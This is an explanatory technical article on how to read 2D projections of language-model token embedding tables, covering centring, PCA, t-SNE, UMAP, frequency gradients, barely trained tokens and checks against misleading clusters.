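Suppose an embedding table has 768 dimensions, as in the smaller GPT-2, and its rows form a perfectly round cloud with a mean-norm ratio of 0.52. If every row has length 1, μ has length 0.52 and accounts for 0.52², or 27%, of the total squared length. The other 73% is spread evenly over 768 directions, with about 0.1% in each.

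| | First axis | Second axis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without centring, share of squared length | 27.1% | 0.1% | 27.2% |
| After centring, share of variance | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.26% |

Without centring, a typical token has a first coordinate of 0.52 ± 0.03 and a second coordinate of 0 ± 0.03. The plot therefore shows a small disc far from the origin. Seen from the origin, the disc fills a narrow wedge, with 95% of the tokens within about 7 degrees of the first axis.

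That angle makes the cone look narrower than it is. The average row in this table lies about 59 degrees from μ, but the plot shows the whole length of μ and only one of the 767 directions perpendicular to it, so it leaves out nearly everything that separates a token from the common direction. A wedge in an uncentred plot is evidence of a common component, but the background cosine gives a much better estimate of the cone's width.

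If the software fits the axes to the points and leaves out the origin, the same disc looks like an ordinary round cloud.

If the cloud of embeddings is perfectly round, the two axes show only about 0.3% of the variance after centring. Two tokens at the same spot in the plot can still differ in the other 766 directions, and are on average 99.9% as far apart as any other pair, so closeness in the plot is almost no evidence of similarity. Real embedding tables are usually less round, so their first two components can show more, and the share of variance indicates how much.

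### t-SNE and UMAP

Unlike SVD and PCA, t-SNE doesn't draw the vectors along fixed directions. It tries to place each token near the tokens that are its neighbours in the full space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the algorithm as follows. For a token with vector x_i, the weight of another token j as its neighbour is

e^(−|x_j − x_i|² / 2σ_i²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all other tokens.

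The algorithm sets the width σ_i for each token so that every token has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is a setting called the perplexity (unrelated to the perplexity of a language model). The algorithm then averages the two weights between each pair of tokens. It gives the tokens positions in the plane and computes similar weights from those positions, using 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential. It then moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of weights.

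UMAP also starts from each token's nearest neighbours and measures distances relative to its surroundings. In the plane, it pulls neighbours together and pushes other tokens apart.

Centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so with that distance it can alter either map only through rounding or a different random start.

The mean can affect maps built from cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), a popular choice for embeddings. If all rows have the same length and the same angle to μ, the raw cosine is b + (1 − b)c, as in the heatmap, where c is the centred cosine. The distance is then (1 − b)(1 − c), so the background b multiplies every distance by 1 − b. The widths σ_i in t-SNE adjust to this scaling, so even a background of 0.99 would leave the map unchanged in exact arithmetic. The mean distorts a cosine-based map only when some tokens lie closer to μ than others, as rare tokens often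 do.

The example from the previous section shows the distortion. P and Q are unrelated tokens with residuals of length 1, X and Y are related tokens with residuals of length 4, and μ has length 2.

| Pair | Cosine distance, raw | Euclidean distance, raw or centred | Cosine distance, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (unrelated) | 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| X and Y (related) | 0.56 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| P and X (unrelated) | 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

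Maps based on raw cosines or Euclidean distance would both group P with Q. μ doesn't affect Euclidean distance, but tokens with short residuals are close to everything near the centre. X is even closer to P than to its relative Y in Euclidean distance. Only the centred cosine puts X and Y closest together, so the best way to compare meanings is to centre the table and then use cosine distance.

### Published projections

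The early plots of transformer embeddings in a narrow cone, including those of Gao and colleagues, were made using SVD without centring, so they can't show how tightly the vectors cluster around the common direction.

Projections from 2021 show the embedding tables of RoBERTa-large and the 12-layer GPT-2 before and after centring. In both, centring turns a cone on one side of the origin into a rounder cloud around it, as the displaced-cloud explanation predicts. But the clouds aren't perfectly round. GPT-2's uncentred plot runs from about 1 to 3 along the first axis and from −1 to 1 along the second, whereas a round cloud with the same mean and row lengths would run only from about 1.5 to 2.6 and from −0.5 to 0.5. Either these two directions have more variance than most, or some tokens lie unusually far out.

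Machina and Mercer drew output tables in the same way, without centring. Only the embeddings of the two smallest Pythia models formed a narrow cone, while those of the large models formed an X shape near the origin. They take this as a sign that the dimensions outside the plot may matter a good deal for isotropy.

A displaced round cloud can't produce an X. The shape suggests that some tokens extend along one diagonal and some along the other. SVD guarantees only that the products of the two coordinates sum to zero over all tokens, and the two arms of an X can cancel each other to give that sum. These tables' centred I(W) of almost 1 doesn't rule out such a shape. The two axes may hold so little of the total squared length that the X hardly affects the rest of the table. Each axis's share of that total would help to show whether this is the case.

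Machina and Mercer don't explain Falcon-7B's odd projection, which centring doesn't change. The obvious next step would be to list the tokens in each part of the plot and check whether they share a script, a spelling pattern or a frequency range.

Projections of newer input embedding tables are scarce. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made a t-SNE map of Mistral Nemo's trained input table. The map shows loose groups of words with related meanings in an otherwise mostly uniform cloud.

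The lack of clear groups in such a map doesn't mean that the model understands little. Bochkov also trained small models, with up to 0.5 billion parameters, using input vectors that were made from images of the tokens' characters and stayed fixed throughout training. Their training loss followed almost the same curve as that of models with ordinary learned tables, so the later layers can learn a great deal without any meaning in the input table. Bochkov's stronger claim, that fixed vectors improve reasoning, has weak support. The models with fixed vectors scored 22.3 on the multiple-choice test MMLU and those with learned vectors scored 11.4, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

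### Frequency gradients

The pattern most likely to remain after centring is a gradual change from frequent tokens on one side to rare ones on the other, as in the plots of RoBERTa-large and GPT-2.

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds a related pattern in the output tables of recent language models. It estimates token frequencies from public text and computes the "average token", the vector that the output table would turn into those frequencies. It then measures how much each singular direction contributes to this vector. The directions with the highest and lowest singular values contribute most, and rare or randomly chosen tokens depend on them much less.

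A two-dimensional plot uses the directions with the highest values, so it tends to select directions related to frequency. If common English words appear on the left side of a plot and obscure fragments on the right, frequency is a better first guess than meaning for what the horizontal axis represents.

### Barely trained tokens

Tokens that hardly ever occurred in a model's training text often form their own group. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens in more than 20 open models. They picked candidates using only the tokenizer and the embedding tables, then tested each one with prompts asking the model to repeat it. They counted a candidate as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

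Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. There were 14 in Pythia-6.9B, 2,450 in Qwen1.5-32B and 3,161 in Gemma-2B. Models that reused a tokenizer built on different text tended to have more. The confirmed tokens include fragments of usernames, archaic Chinese characters and *_SolidGoldMagikarp*, where the underscore represents a leading space.

Where these tokens appear in a plot depends on the table and on how the developers applied weight decay:

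| Table | What happens to the row of a token that never occurs | Likely position in a PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| Output or tied | Training pushes it away from the hidden states | A group on one side |
| Separate input table with weight decay on every row | It shrinks towards zero | A dense spot at −μ |
| Separate input table without such decay | It keeps its random starting value, which is usually short | A small cloud around −μ |

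PCA puts the mean at the centre of the plot, so the origin of the embedding space appears at −μ. If the embeddings have only a weak common component, this point is close to the centre. Pythia belongs in the last row of the table because its weight decay applies only to the token embeddings that the model uses in a given training step.

BERT's unused tokens are an example of the one-sided group. Land and Bartolo suggest that the direction these tokens share is useful to the model because a hidden state can lower all their scores at once.

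These groups are often the rare-token end of the frequency gradient. For OLMo v1.7 7B, Land and Bartolo measured the length of each token's input row and the distance of its output row from those of known untrained tokens. Both measures closely tracked how many times the token appeared in the first pass through the training data, over ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones.

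A separate cluster can also reflect when tokens entered the vocabulary. Rakuten 7B is a Japanese model whose developers added tokens to an existing vocabulary and then continued training. When Land and Bartolo plotted two of their measures against each other, the added tokens formed a distinct cluster. The timing of their addition explains the cluster as well as their language does, so colouring such a plot by language would not establish that the model represents Japanese separately.

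### When neighbourhood maps mislead

Clear clusters in a t-SNE map can come from data with hardly any clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove this from the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The addition multiplies each exponential in the neighbour weights by e^(−C/2σ_i²), and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose the squared distances between points are 1 within each of two clusters and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, so the clusters are clearly separated. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters are now barely distinguishable, but t-SNE gives the same map. The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

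High-dimensional embeddings are vulnerable to this because their distances are already nearly equal. In a round cloud with 768 dimensions, most distances between tokens are within a few per cent of the average. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes, and UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

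But ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also help t-SNE find real clusters, because random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters when they are round and well separated in the data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also rates t-SNE and UMAP as the most suitable methods for finding clusters and PCA as unsuitable. A cluster in a t-SNE map is still best treated as a hypothesis to test with distances in the full space.

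Points near the mean can hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two well-separated clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot barely changed. In high-dimensional space, the mean is closer to nearly every point than the points are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. One such point had less effect on UMAP, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

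Barely trained tokens, such as the 936 or so very short rows in the gpt-oss table, could have this effect. If the table belongs to GPT-OSS-120B, with an average row length of roughly 98, two unrelated ordinary rows lie about 135 apart, while a very short row is only about 98 from an ordinary one. Two ordinary tokens would be closer to each other than to the very short rows only if their centred cosine were above about 0.47. The estimate is rough because row lengths vary a great deal, but it's a strong reason to remove very short rows before making a map with Euclidean distance.

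Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE tends to place them in the nearest group. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can draw a single point only a limited distance from the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. PCA is therefore better for spotting tokens with unusual vectors.

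UMAP assumes that the data lie near a manifold, a smooth shape with the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the two-dimensional surface of a ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) note in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that UMAP will fit some smooth structure to any data and gives no warning when none exists.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token as r grows. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4 on a flat sheet and by 8 in a solid block. The slope of the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of the radius is therefore the local number of dimensions. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a manifold around that token. The test uses only distances, so μ doesn't affect it.

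| Input table | Tokens that fail the test | Vocabulary | Local dimensions, middle half of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 | 50,257 | 20 to 531 |
| Llemma-7B | 33 | 32,016 | 4,096 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 32,016 | 9 to 220 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 | 50,254 | 2 to 235 |

The failures are statistically strong but involve only about 0.1% of each vocabulary. More tokens may lack a smooth neighbourhood, because passing the test isn't evidence of one. A shape with very sharp curves could also fail the test.

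Local dimension varies widely in GPT-2's token embedding table. One token's neighbourhood may spread in 20 directions and another's in more than 500, but a map draws both in two. Because t-SNE also gives every token about the same effective number of neighbours, dense and sparse regions can look alike. Robinson and colleagues predict from a mathematical argument that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they didn't measure responses.

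### Checking a projection

Colouring the points by the logarithm of token frequency is the most useful single check. If nobody has published the counts, a token's position in the vocabulary is a fair substitute for many tokenizers. Colouring the same plot by row length can reveal barely trained tokens, and colouring it by script can reveal languages. If one of these properties explains a pattern, the plot is little evidence that the pattern reflects meaning.

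A plot should be labelled with how much of the table it shows, which for PCA is the share of variance along each axis. In a perfectly round cloud with d dimensions, the two axes hold 2/d of the variance. Chance makes the share slightly higher in a finite table, about 0.33% for 50,257 random rows with 768 dimensions. For SVD without centring, the label should give the share due to μ separately. Otherwise, readers could mistake the 27% in the example above for a finding about the tokens.

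A random table with the same mean provides a direct comparison. Each of its rows is μ plus a random residual, and the residuals average to zero and have the same total variance as the real ones. Both tables are plotted with the same settings, and an uncentred plot of the random one will also contain a wedge. A second random table, in which each residual has the same length as the residual of a real token, tests whether unequal lengths alone can produce the groups. Only patterns that are missing from both random tables need an explanation.

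t-SNE and UMAP maps also need several runs with different random seeds. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who use these maps to sort cells, warns that each run can look different and that the orientation of a UMAP plot and the distances between its groups are meaningless. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers commonly interpret such distances anyway. Varying the perplexity or the number of neighbours is also worthwhile, as is repeating the map without very short rows.

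A cluster that appears in all of these runs may still be weak because, by the theorem of Bergam and colleagues, strongly and weakly clustered datasets can give identical maps at every perplexity. The remaining check is to compute, from the centred vectors, the average cosine within the cluster and between the cluster and other tokens of similar frequency, and to report both next to the map.
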